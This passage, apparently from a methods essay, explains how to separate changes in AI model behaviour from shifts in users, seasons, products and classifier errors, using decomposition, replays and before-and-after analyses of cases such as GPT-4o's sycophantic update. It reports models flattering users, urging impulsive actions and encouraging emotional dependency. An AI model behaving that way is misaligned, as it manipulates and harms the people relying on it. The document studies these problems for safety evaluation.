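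New models could still have caused the gradual rise, because users can take weeks to switch to a new one. Suppose the classifier flags 4 per cent of conversations with the old model and 6 per cent with the new one, and the new model handles 10, 40, 70 and then 90 per cent of conversations in its first four months. The overall rate climbs from 4.2 to 4.8, 5.4 and 5.8 per cent, even though the new model behaved the same way from its first day. Monthly averages also blur sudden changes, so a formal test for a jump at release needs data from shorter intervals.

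By mid-December 2025, however, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 together handled only about 0.6 per cent of Claude conversations, while Sonnet 4.5 handled 62 per cent. If the models' behaviour kept the flagged rate high as users moved to newer models, those models must have behaved similarly.

Sharma and colleagues could not tell several other explanations apart. Users may have had more troubles, which the researchers think unlikely, or become more willing to mention them. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. A Claude release may also have set off a feedback loop by changing who used Claude, who rated it and how people talked to it.

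Fewer complaints about failed tasks would also raise the flagged share of the remaining ratings, but this effect was probably modest. Thumbs up rose from 75.7 per cent of the sampled ratings in October 2024 to 83.7 per cent a year later. Even if every flagged conversation had a thumbs up, and the flagged share of thumbs-up conversations stayed constant, the overall flagged rate would have risen by only about a tenth, for example from 4.0 to 4.4 per cent. Three-quarters of the rise in approval had also happened by April, before the flagged rate started rising fastest. The calculation is rough because the kinds of conversation that got a thumbs up probably changed as well. Software development, for instance, made up a shrinking share of the ratings.

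### School terms, weekends and nights

The steep rise also began around the start of the US school holidays. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports more than 460 million US prompts a week about classwork and homework at the school-year peak and more than 180 million a week in summer, a drop of roughly 60 per cent.

When homework conversations decline, other conversations make up a larger share of the total. Suppose 40 of every 100 conversations in May are about schoolwork and the classifier flags none of them, while it flags 2 per cent of the other 60. The overall rate is 1.2 per cent. If the number of schoolwork conversations falls by 60 per cent in June and nothing else changes, only 76 conversations remain and the rate rises to 1.6 per cent. This shift wouldn't explain a rise within subjects such as mental health, which include little homework.

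Press reports describe a similar summer slump on OpenRouter, a platform that gives people access to models from many companies. According to Sherwood News (2025), average ChatGPT use there more than halved between May and June 2025, to 36.7 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day. TechRadar (2025) reports a rebound to 78.3 billion on 18 September. Futurism notes that OpenRouter's data don't cover every ChatGPT user, so OpenAI's own counts are better evidence.

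The school calendar may also matter less for a general assistant than for a study tool. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) found that students' questions peaked before exams and dipped in the autumn break. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), four course chatbots got nearly half of their use in a single week, but use of an unrestricted assistant had no significant spikes during the semester.

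What people discuss with an AI assistant can change with the season, the day and the hour. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot between January and September 2025. School subjects such as science became less prominent in summer, and entertainment became more prominent. People asked about programming more than games on weekdays, and about games more than programming at weekends. Religion and philosophy rose in the rankings during the night, and conversations about relationships surged on Valentine's Day.

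In June 2025, personal growth and wellness also appeared among the ten most common topics on Copilot's desktop version, then dropped out in July. A new Claude model is unlikely to have changed Microsoft's traffic, so factors common to both assistants may have caused some of that summer's personal conversations. This evidence is weak because it covers one topic in one month. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also compare ranks, and a topic can rise in rank because others became less popular.

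Conversations can also differ by time of day. In the text-message crisis counselling studied in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020), 28 per cent of morning conversations involved suicidal thoughts, compared with 22 per cent of afternoon conversations. A company that sampled afternoon conversations one month and morning conversations the next could mistake this difference for a trend.

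One year of data can't separate season from trend. A simple model of the flagged rate is:

flagged rate in a month = long-term trend + usual effect of that calendar month + effect of the new model + everything else

If the data include only one June, after the release, researchers can't tell whether the season or the model had the larger effect. A second year of data helps because they can subtract the May-to-June change in a year without a release from the same change in the release year. If the rate rose by 0.5 points in 2024, without a release, and by 0.8 points in 2025, with one, season would account for 0.5 points of the 2025 rise, leaving 0.3 points unexplained.

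The subtraction assumes the seasonal effect is the same size every year, which is doubtful for a young product. Traffic to the ChatGPT website fell 9.7 per cent from May to June 2023, according to Business Insider's *School's out for summer* (2023). The AI researcher François Chollet told Fortune (2023) that such dips appear only in fully mature apps, because rapid adoption hides them in newer ones. The mix of conversations could therefore change with the school year even while total use keeps growing.

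The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied cover two Octobers. The flagged rate was higher in the second, so a regular yearly cycle can't explain the whole rise, though it could have affected when the rate rose fastest. The markers of adopted false beliefs look more seasonal because they peaked in summer and then partly declined, but one summer of data isn't enough to tell whether they follow a yearly cycle.

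### Changes to the product

A company can alter an assistant considerably without changing the model, for example by adding memory. Suppose a woman asks, "Should I go on Saturday?" An assistant without memory would need her to explain what is happening on Saturday. If its memory includes that her sister is getting married that day and that she feels belittled by her sister, the same model may give a confident opinion about the family. In a log that omits the stored memory, the model's behaviour would seem to have changed.

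Voice affects how long people talk and what they talk about. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT. People spent significantly more time with voice, and the most with a version designed to sound engaging. Among participants free to choose their own topics, Phang and colleagues found significantly more small talk with the engaging voice. A company that introduced voice could therefore see more casual and personal conversations even if it attracted no new users.

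Free access and age limits change who uses an assistant. If a company makes a paid assistant free, people who wouldn't pay for a work tool may start using it for personal questions. A stricter age limit could lower the flagged rate by removing teenagers, whom Sharma and colleagues' screening instructions treat as potentially vulnerable. Costa-Gomes and colleagues exclude business accounts, so if employees moved from personal accounts to business ones, the conversations left in the data would become more personal.

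Several such changes can fall close together, as they did around OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Dai and colleagues, who traced the rise in Reddit posts about therapy and emotional attachment to around that date, modelled the share of posts about each topic as a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major releases:

share on day t = starting level + sum over releases of (change in slope × days since that release)

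The term for a release is zero until the release happens. OpenAI had introduced memory in April, so a change in the trend that began with memory could be attributed to GPT-4o, released a few weeks later. OpenAI also made GPT-4o available to free users, and Advanced Voice Mode followed in July. Dai and colleagues mention memory and voice, and make no formal causal claim. Their dates show roughly when the posts began to increase, but not which of these changes was responsible.

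Replacing the default model can also change whose views researchers see. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Reddit's main ChatGPT forum received about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125 a day over the three years. Of 1,332 posts complaining about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations, at least 30.5 per cent involved emotional engagement. People attached to the old model had a strong reason to post that week, so any difference from July's posts could partly reflect a change in who was posting. Some of these people may also have left ChatGPT, which would make the remaining users less attached on average.

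### Separating composition from rates

In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a standard method for calculating how much of a rise in a rate comes from a change in who is in the data. It applies, for example, when the share of conversations from vulnerable users doubles between two periods and flagged rates rise among both vulnerable users and everyone else.

| Group | First period: share | First period: flagged | Second period: share | Second period: flagged |
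|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vulnerable users | 10% | 4% | 20% | 5% |
| Other users | 90% | 1% | 80% | 1.25% |
| All conversations | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 2.0% |

The overall rate rises by 0.7 percentage points. The Kitagawa decomposition splits this into two sums over the groups:

change in overall rate = sum of (change in share × average rate) + sum of (average share × change in rate)

"Average" here means the midpoint between the two periods. The composition part is

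0.10 × 4.5 − 0.10 × 1.125 = 0.34 points,

and the rate part is

0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.36 points.

About half of the rise would therefore have other causes, even if the change in the vulnerable share explained the rest. Using midpoints is a convention. If the calculation instead used the first period's rates and shares throughout, composition would contribute 0.30 points and rates 0.325, leaving 0.075 points that arise only because both changed together.

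Real changes in composition can be as large as the one in the example. Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 per cent of ChatGPT traffic in a year. Copilot users asked much more about programming in January than in September, by which time society, culture and history had become more prominent topics. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that writing often made up between a third and a half of monthly conversations in the public WildChat collection in 2023 and early 2024, but was less consistently dominant from late 2024.

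It's harder to tell whether the people or their habits changed. Costa-Gomes and colleagues think both changed on Copilot, as existing users found new uses for it and less technical people joined. Microsoft could check by following January's users to September, provided it accounted for those who left.

A new model can also change the measured composition of its users. If it responds so warmly that people start confiding in it, the classifier may count more of them as vulnerable. The decomposition would attribute the resulting rise to composition, although the model caused it. Researchers can avoid this by defining the groups with characteristics recorded before the release, such as answers to a sign-up survey.

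### When the rate rises within a group

A rise within every group still doesn't prove that the model's behaviour changed, because the mix of users inside each group may have shifted. In the example, suppose the vulnerable users include some in acute crisis, whose conversations have a flagged rate of 9 per cent, and others with milder troubles, whose rate is 3 per cent. If the users in crisis go from a sixth of the group's conversations to a third, the group's rate rises from 4 to 5 per cent. Similarly, if some of the other users have a rate of 3 per cent and the rest 0.5 per cent, that group's rate rises from 1 to 1.25 per cent when the share of conversations from the higher-rate users grows from 20 to 30 per cent. The whole 0.36 points would then also come from a change in the mix of users, at a finer level than the researcher measured.

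The same applies to Sharma and colleagues' check within subject areas, because people who discuss the same subject can differ considerably. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), people with at least moderate depressive symptoms confided a great deal in 34.6 per cent of their health conversations, compared with 26.1 per cent for other people. But if people with such symptoms grew from a quarter to half of those asking about health, the overall figure would rise only from about 28 to 30 per cent. A difference of this size could contribute to a rise within a subject but couldn't produce a large one by itself.

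People can also change how they talk to the assistant. In March a man asks, "Should I text my ex?" By August he is used to confiding in the assistant and writes, "I haven't slept since she left, just tell me whether to text her." He gets a more directive answer in August, but the March model might have answered the August message the same way. To establish that the model's behaviour changed, a researcher has to compare the March and August models' replies to the same message.

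The labels add to this problem because they depend partly on what users do. Under Sharma and colleagues' rubric, a conversation has moderate potential for distorted actions when the user regularly hands significant decisions to the AI. If more users did this, the rate of such conversations would rise even if the new model replied exactly as the old one would have.

Any two series that rise fairly steadily over the same period will be strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other. Over 14 months, Sharma and colleagues found that when mental health made up more of the ratings, a higher proportion of mental health conversations had disempowerment potential (correlation 0.92). They say this is consistent with users preferring such conversations, but acknowledge that other factors could explain it. For software development the correlation was −0.92. Since that subject's share of the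 ratings was falling, the proportion of its conversations with disempowerment potential probably rose too, which suggests that the increase wasn't confined to emotional subjects. A stricter test would be to check whether the months with unusually large increases in one series also had them in the other.

### Errors in the classifier

When the behaviour under study is rare, a small change in a classifier's errors can look like a large change in the behaviour. The flagged rate is

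flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate,

where sensitivity is the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake.

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations are manipulative and the classifier catches 80 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it also flags about 100 harmless conversations, for a total of about 180. If the false-positive rate rises to 0.2 per cent, it flags about 200 harmless conversations, and the total rises to about 280. The flagged rate has then risen by about 55 per cent, although the true rate of manipulation has not changed.

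A company can change the measured rate by upgrading its classifier or rewriting the prompts. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by using the same classifier and prompts for every month. However, even a fixed classifier can make more mistakes when the conversations change. Their classifier was meant to detect users who treat the assistant as an authority, but some of the conversations it flagged contained computer code with comments such as "Problem solved, my master". If jokes like that became more common among programmers, the measured rate of deference would rise even if users were no more deferential.

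Longer conversations can also raise the flagged rate, even if the classifier makes no mistakes. If each exchange has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing something that gets the whole conversation flagged, the classifier will flag about 1 per cent of conversations with ten exchanges and about 2 per cent of those with twenty.

The validation by Sharma and colleagues was too small to detect changes in accuracy over time. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven measures, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74 per cent of those labels exactly. Even if the classifier had made no false alarms on one measure in 50 harmless conversations, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 6 per cent.

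Small errors affect the main trend less than the invented example, because several per cent of the rated conversations were flagged. An extra 0.1 percentage points of false positives would barely change a rate of 4 per cent. It would matter more for the markers of adopted false beliefs, which peaked at about 1 per cent, and much more for severe disempowerment potential in ordinary traffic, where each of the three kinds appeared in fewer than 0.1 per cent of conversations.

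The screening software also can't account for much of the rise. In validation it wrongly discarded 11.7 per cent of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If that share had fallen to zero over the year, the flagged rate would have risen by about 13 per cent, for example from 4.0 to 4.5 per cent.

Estimating a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent directly, to within 0.05 percentage points, takes about 15,000 harmless conversations that people have checked. Checking a few hundred flagged conversations each month takes less work. In the invented example, reviewers would find that about 44 per cent of flagged conversations were genuine cases in the first period and 29 per cent in the second. Multiplying each share by that period's flagged rate gives 0.08 per cent both times, so the apparent rise disappears. This check can't detect a change in the share of real cases that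 the classifier misses. To detect that, people have to read conversations it didn't flag.

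## Replaying the same conversations through different model versions

A company can test whether a new model behaves differently by giving the old and new models the same messages. This is called a replay, and it has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from a fixed period, such as March, each with the conversation that led up to it.
2. Have each version write the next response, with the same stored memories, settings and system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model). Responses vary from run to run, so several are better than one.
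3. Have people or software grade the responses without knowing which version wrote them.
4. Subtract the old version's score from the new version's for each message, then average the differences.

Both versions answer the same messages, so differences in users, season or rating habits can't explain a gap between them. To investigate the rise in the flagged rate among Anthropic's rated conversations, researchers could send conversations from before May 2025 to both the older Claude models and the ones released that month. If the flagged rates were equal, a difference in how the models answer such messages could not explain the rise.

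Pairing also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose a classifier labels both versions' responses to 10,000 messages:

| | New version flagged | New version not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old version flagged | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Old version not flagged | 70 | 9,830 | 9,900 |
| Total | 130 | 9,870 | 10,000 |

The new version has 30 more flagged responses, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 50. If the two versions had answered separate sets of 10,000 messages, the same totals would give an interval of roughly 0 to 60.

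If a company changed its system prompt when it released the new model, it can replay the conversations with all four combinations of old or new model and old or new prompt to see which change mattered. But a replay doesn't correct for how conversations entered the sample. If the company replays only rated conversations, the result applies only to those.

### Three OpenAI models and a claim of lost empathy

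In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) replayed scripted conversations to examine whether newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy, as users protesting that model's withdrawal had claimed. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios of ten user messages each, eight about mental health and six about companionship. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each went through every scenario five times, producing 2,100 responses in total. An automated grader scored every response from 1 to 10 on six measures.

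| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Significant difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | Yes |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | No |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | No |

The newer models were better at recognising danger but more likely to give advice the grader considered unsafe. Some gaps were much larger at particular points in a conversation. When a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm described her distress, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection in its second and third responses, while GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8. Each average comes from only five runs.

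Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in the balance between caution and alertness for a loss of empathy. The scores don't establish this, partly because the system prompt told every model to be warm, which may have removed the difference users noticed. The grader is also a product of the first author's company, and nobody had yet checked it against human experts' ratings. If it gives high marks to stock expressions of sympathy, a response that users find cold could still score 9.

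The models also differed from the product people had used. The researchers tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, without ChatGPT's own instructions or memory. They compared it with the smallest model of the GPT-5 generation, not GPT-5 itself, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. They also treated each model's 70 conversations as independent, although these came from only 14 scripts, and lost much of the precision that a replay offers by not comparing the models scenario by scenario.

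None of the six measures assesses manipulation. The closest is boundary safety, which covers whether the assistant keeps an appropriate relationship with the user. All three models scored so near the maximum on it that any difference between them would be hard to detect.

No user read any of the 2,100 responses, so the study can't show how they would have affected anyone. Like every replay, it measures only how the model's behaviour changes between versions.

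### Replays of real traffic

Companies can replay real conversations instead of scripts. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers wrote about tests based on ChatGPT traffic. A larger study followed in 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut conversations off after a randomly chosen user message, had a newer model write the next response, and used a grader based on GPT-5 to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

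They aimed to forecast how often each type of disallowed content would occur after the newer model's release. Among types whose rates later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests using deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

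One category, "emotional reliance", includes encouraging harmful dependency and manipulating the user. The replay forecast that its rate would fall slightly, from the 12.6 per 100,000 responses recorded for GPT-5.2 to 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate after release rose to 32.1.

To find out why forecasts fail, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release period. This splits the error into two factors:

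actual rate ÷ forecast = (actual rate ÷ GPT-5.4's rate on its own users' conversations) × (GPT-5.4's rate on its own users' conversations ÷ forecast)

The first factor reflects differences between the test setup and the live product. The second reflects changes in the conversations that users bring to the model. The differences in setup caused most of the worst errors, and without them the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, so changes in the conversations probably can't explain that whole error.

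To compare two model versions, a company should generate fresh responses from both in the same replay setup, which requires keeping the old model available. If it instead compares the new model's replayed responses with the old model's recorded responses from live use, the setup could cause any difference it finds.

The same data show why raw trends are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed its system prompts during these periods, so users weren't the only source of variation.

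The replay left out ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, conversations with attachments, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. People may well choose Temporary Chats for their most private problems, so the sample may miss some of the conversations where manipulation matters most.

An advantage of real conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge, it classified about 5 per cent of both live and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests. The conventional tests were mainly exams, coding tasks and staged opportunities to misbehave, so a model might not recognise a scripted emotional conversation as a test as easily.

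Outsiders can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, sent about 100,000 WildChat conversations to five OpenAI models. The conversations dated from 2023 and 2024, yet the rates of misbehaviour in the replays correlated with those in recent ChatGPT traffic (0.65). Telling models apart this way is harder. In the related analysis by Williams and colleagues, WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so they provide little evidence about attachment that builds up slowly.

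### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

A replay can also help separate what users want from what a system pushes on them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, did this with the viewing histories of 125 people, most of them heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The other three followed recommendations, choosing either the top suggestion beside the video, a random suggestion from the same list or a random one from the homepage. The researchers calculated:

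user preference = partisanship of the videos the person chose − partisanship of the videos the recommendations led to

The difference was positive on average, and larger for people who had watched more far-right videos. Relying on recommendations therefore led to more moderate viewing than the person's own choices did. In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

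Earlier recommendations may have shaped what people chose to watch, so the difference doesn't measure preference alone. The bots also have no beliefs to change, so the experiment can't show how the videos affected people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommendations.

A researcher could adapt the design to assistants. Suppose a woman's chat log begins with complaints about her partner. In one copy of the conversation, a bot sends her original messages. In another, it accepts every follow-up the assistant offers, such as "Would you like me to list the warning signs?" If the second copy ends with a much harsher view of her partner, the assistant is pushing the conversation in that direction. This is harder to do than on YouTube, where the bot only had to click on a video, because a bot in a conversation has to write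 something a person might have written.

### When conversations diverge

Suppose a man asks whether he should text his ex. The old model says yes, and he replies, "OK, sending it now." In the replay, the new model asks what he hopes will happen. A real user would probably answer the question, but the next recorded message is still "OK, sending it now," so the new model has to respond to an exchange that is unlikely to occur in real use.

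Such errors accumulate. If each new response has a 20 per cent chance of making the next recorded message unrealistic, only 13 per cent (0.8⁹) of conversations with ten user messages stay realistic to the end. Keeman and Keeman's scripts have the same weakness, because the user's second message is the same whether the first response was kind or dismissive.

In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play the user and measured how much the source of the user's messages matters. Models passed a test if their final answer took proper account of what the user had said earlier. They passed 36.5 per cent of 200 cases when the simulated user reacted to them, and 35.0 per cent when it repeated recorded messages. These averages are close, but individual results often depended on whose conversation the messages came from. Where one model had passed and another had failed,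 giving the failing model the user messages from the passing model's conversation turned 45.8 per cent of the failures into passes. The reverse swap turned 54.2 per cent of passes into failures. When a model received messages from its own earlier conversation, only 3.6 per cent of results changed.

Williams and colleagues stopped after one new response, which avoids unrealistic user messages. But the old model's earlier replies remain in the conversation and can influence the new model. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models use software tools in conversation, warns that models may imitate the style of earlier replies.

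Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how a model's earlier replies affect its results on tasks such as coding and mathematics. They replaced all the earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's messages, which raised the average final score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when they replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done badly, at least one replacement improved the result in 63.7 per cent of those conversations.

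If the old model has called a user "darling" for twenty messages, the new one may continue, and the replay would understate the difference between them. Replaying only the first message of each conversation avoids this, but it can't detect manipulation that develops over many messages.

### Simulated users and re-weighting

To study longer conversations, researchers can have a language model play the user and react to each version's responses. This keeps the conversation coherent, but the reactions are invented. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) calls the difference between simulated and real users a "reality gap" and considers convincing simulation an unsolved problem in fields such as medicine and law. Chen and colleagues found that changing the language model behind their simulated user altered pass rates by no more than 4 per cent, and human reviewers found its conversations natural. But they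 acknowledge that their review couldn't cover the full range of emotional or inconsistent users, who are especially important in research on manipulation. A company could check its simulator by giving it the first half of old conversations and comparing its next messages with what the users wrote.

Re-weighting uses only real conversations. The researcher takes conversations with the old model and gives more weight to those in which it happened to reply as the new model would. Each conversation's weight is the product, over all its replies, of

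probability that the new model gives this reply ÷ probability that the old model gives it.

Two models rarely write the same text, so in practice the researcher has to group replies into types and assume that replies of the same type affect users in the same way. Suppose the old model gives a warm reply 20 per cent of the time, at random, and the new one 60 per cent. Each warm reply multiplies a conversation's weight by 3 (0.6 ÷ 0.2), and each plain one multiplies it by 0.5 (0.4 ÷ 0.8). After ten replies, a conversation with only warm replies has a weight of 59,049, and one with only plain replies about 0.001.

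A few conversations then dominate the result. In this example, each additional reply halves the effective sample size, so 100,000 conversations of ten replies each provide about as much information as 98 unweighted ones. Researchers call this problem the curse of horizon. Re-weighting also can't estimate the effect of a kind of reply that the old model never gave. But the loss of information is manageable over one or two replies, and the method has an advantage over simulation because the user's next message comes from a real person who read the reply.

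## Before-and-after comparisons at a model switch

When a company replaces the model inside its product, users start getting different replies on a known date. Researchers can then check whether users' behavior changed at the same time, which they can't do with a replay because no user reads the new answers. The usual method is an interrupted time series, which tests whether a measured series jumps or changes slope at that date.

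### Level, trend, jump and change of slope

Suppose a company counts, each week, how many conversations per 1,000 include a user announcing a rash decision, such as quitting a job overnight. The standard equation is

Y(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D(t) + β₃(t − T)D(t) + error,

where Y(t) is the rate in week t, T is the week of the switch, and D(t) is 0 before the switch and 1 from then on. The four coefficients are:

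- β₀, the level at the start of the series
- β₁, the trend before the switch
- β₂, the jump at the switch
- β₃, the change of slope afterwards

Suppose the rate starts at 4 per 1,000 and rises by 0.05 a week. When the new model replaces the old one in week 20, the rate jumps by 0.5, and its weekly rise increases by 0.1 to 0.15. By week 30 the old trend would have reached 5.5, but the actual rate is 7.0. The estimated effect in that week is therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5 per 1,000.

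Subtracting the average before the switch from the average in weeks 20 to 30 gives a difference of about 1.8. The average effect over those weeks is 1.0, and the rest comes from the trend that was already under way.

A model's replies change immediately at the switch, so a measure of its behaviour should jump. Effects on people may build up slowly and appear as a change of slope. A change of slope is weaker evidence than a jump, because other things can affect the series more the longer it runs.

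### Checking that nothing else changed

The method assumes that the outcome would have followed its earlier trend if the company had kept the old model. This assumption fails if anything else that affects the outcome changed at the same time, such as the price, a memory feature or the amount of press coverage.

In one check, the researcher pretends that the switch happened on each of 50 earlier placebo dates and estimates the jump each time. If ten of those dates produce a jump as large as the real one, the real one isn't unusual.

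Another check uses an outcome that the new model shouldn't affect, such as people's first messages, which they write before it has answered them. If these messages sound more desperate after the switch than they did the week before, then the users or their circumstances changed.

A narrow window, such as three days on either side of the switch, leaves less time for other things to change. But publicity about the switch is often greatest in those days, and the researcher has to compare weekends with weekends.

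Neighbouring days also tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call autocorrelation. If the correlation between one day and the next is ρ, and it fades steadily over longer gaps, then n days tell a researcher about as much about an average as

n × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

independent days. With a correlation of 0.6, 100 days are worth only 25, and the true margin of error is twice what a standard regression reports. Newey–West standard errors correct for this, and Dai and colleagues used them to test long-run trends in Reddit posts about ChatGPT.

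The most convincing check is a switch that the company later reverses. If the outcome rises when the new model arrives and falls when the old one returns, any other cause would have to start and stop on the same dates. This works only for effects that can be undone, because a user who quit his job under the new model would still be unemployed when the company restored the old one two days later.

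### Switches at Replika and OpenAI

In February 2023, the companion app Replika withdrew erotic role-play. In one case study reviewed by Lai (2026) in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, users treated the change as the death of their companion and expressed grief and betrayal. The abrupt change suits a before-and-after comparison, but it removed a feature users valued as well as altering how the chatbot replied.

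The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the most promising natural experiment, because OpenAI hadn't announced it in advance and reversed it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

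If the update led to more rash decisions, users' reports of them should have risen on Friday and begun to fall by Tuesday. But the full update was in place for little more than a weekend, and people discuss different things on weekends, so the right comparison is with other weekends. A few days is also too short a period to detect a harm that takes weeks to develop.

OpenAI had A/B tested the update on a small number of users beforehand. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and usage patterns suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. The tests had no adequate measure of sycophancy, and users' approval was a poor substitute because flattery can raise it.

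The episode also can't show which part of the update caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new training reward based on thumbs ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that changes that had looked beneficial separately may have caused the sycophancy together.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, made it ChatGPT's default and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests, it restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports. This reversal is much less useful for comparison than the one in April because subscribers chose whether to go back, and those who did were probably the ones who missed GPT-4o most.

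GPT-5 was also a changing system of several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each message to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, partly according to the type of conversation. OpenAI continually retrains the router on signals such as when users switch models, and smaller models take over when someone reaches a usage limit. Two GPT-5 users may therefore have talked to different models because they discussed different topics.

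OpenAI then kept changing GPT-5. A user's forum post, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, quotes a company notice about making the model warmer because people had found it too formal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that a 3 October update to how ChatGPT's default model handles distress cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent.

Tests by outsiders support the same conclusion. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares results obtained through OpenAI's API in mid-August and early October. GPT-4o behaved much the same both times, but the balance of good and bad behaviour in GPT-5 completely reversed. Differences in how the two sets of researchers ran the tests are less likely to explain this, since they should have affected GPT-4o too.

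In the last switch, OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-5 and several other models. The two weeks' notice gave attached users time to grieve, leave or move their companion elsewhere, so the days just before the retirement aren't an ordinary baseline.

By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on any given day. Even if its retirement had distressed all of them, the rate of distress among all ChatGPT users would have risen by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A researcher would have to follow GPT-4o's remaining users separately, bearing in mind that they were probably unusually attached to it.

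### A companion forum after GPT-5

In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) fitted an interrupted time series to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 75,000 members where people discuss romantic relationships with AI companions. They collected 2,464 posts and 39,403 comments and scored each day's text with a dictionary that rates words for pleasantness and for the sense of control they convey.

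Pleasantness was rising by 0.00017 points a day before 7 August 2025 and fell by 0.00033 points a day afterwards. The sense of control went from rising by 0.00004 points a day to falling by 0.00015. The immediate jumps were small. At these rates, the pleasantness score after 100 days would be about 0.05 points below the old trend, not counting the immediate jump.

The forum's tone declined gradually, whereas a sudden loss should cause a sharp drop followed by some recovery. Lee and colleagues see the release as a long-term turning point for the community, but recurring problems could explain the gradual decline better. Common topics on the forum included refusals, safety guardrails and the automatic rerouting of messages to other models. The researchers collected their data between October and December, so the October update on distress could also have affected the later part of the series.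 Ending the series in September would show whether the decline had begun before that update.

A change in topics could lower the forum's average score even if nobody felt worse about their companion. Threads about model changes and restrictions were 0.88 standard deviations less pleasant than the others. After the release, their share of the discussion rose by 0.85 standard deviations, while the share of creative posts, such as companion photos, fell by 0.69. Estimating the change in tone within each topic would show how much of the decline remains after accounting for the change in topics.

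How the researchers collected posts could also have created part of the trend. Reddit returns at most 1,000 posts per request, so they took the highest-scoring posts and the newest ones, then added others by following individual users. The newest posts all come from the end of the period, so the sample from earlier months relies more on popular posts. If popular posts are more cheerful, the forum will seem to get gloomier even if its mood hasn't changed.

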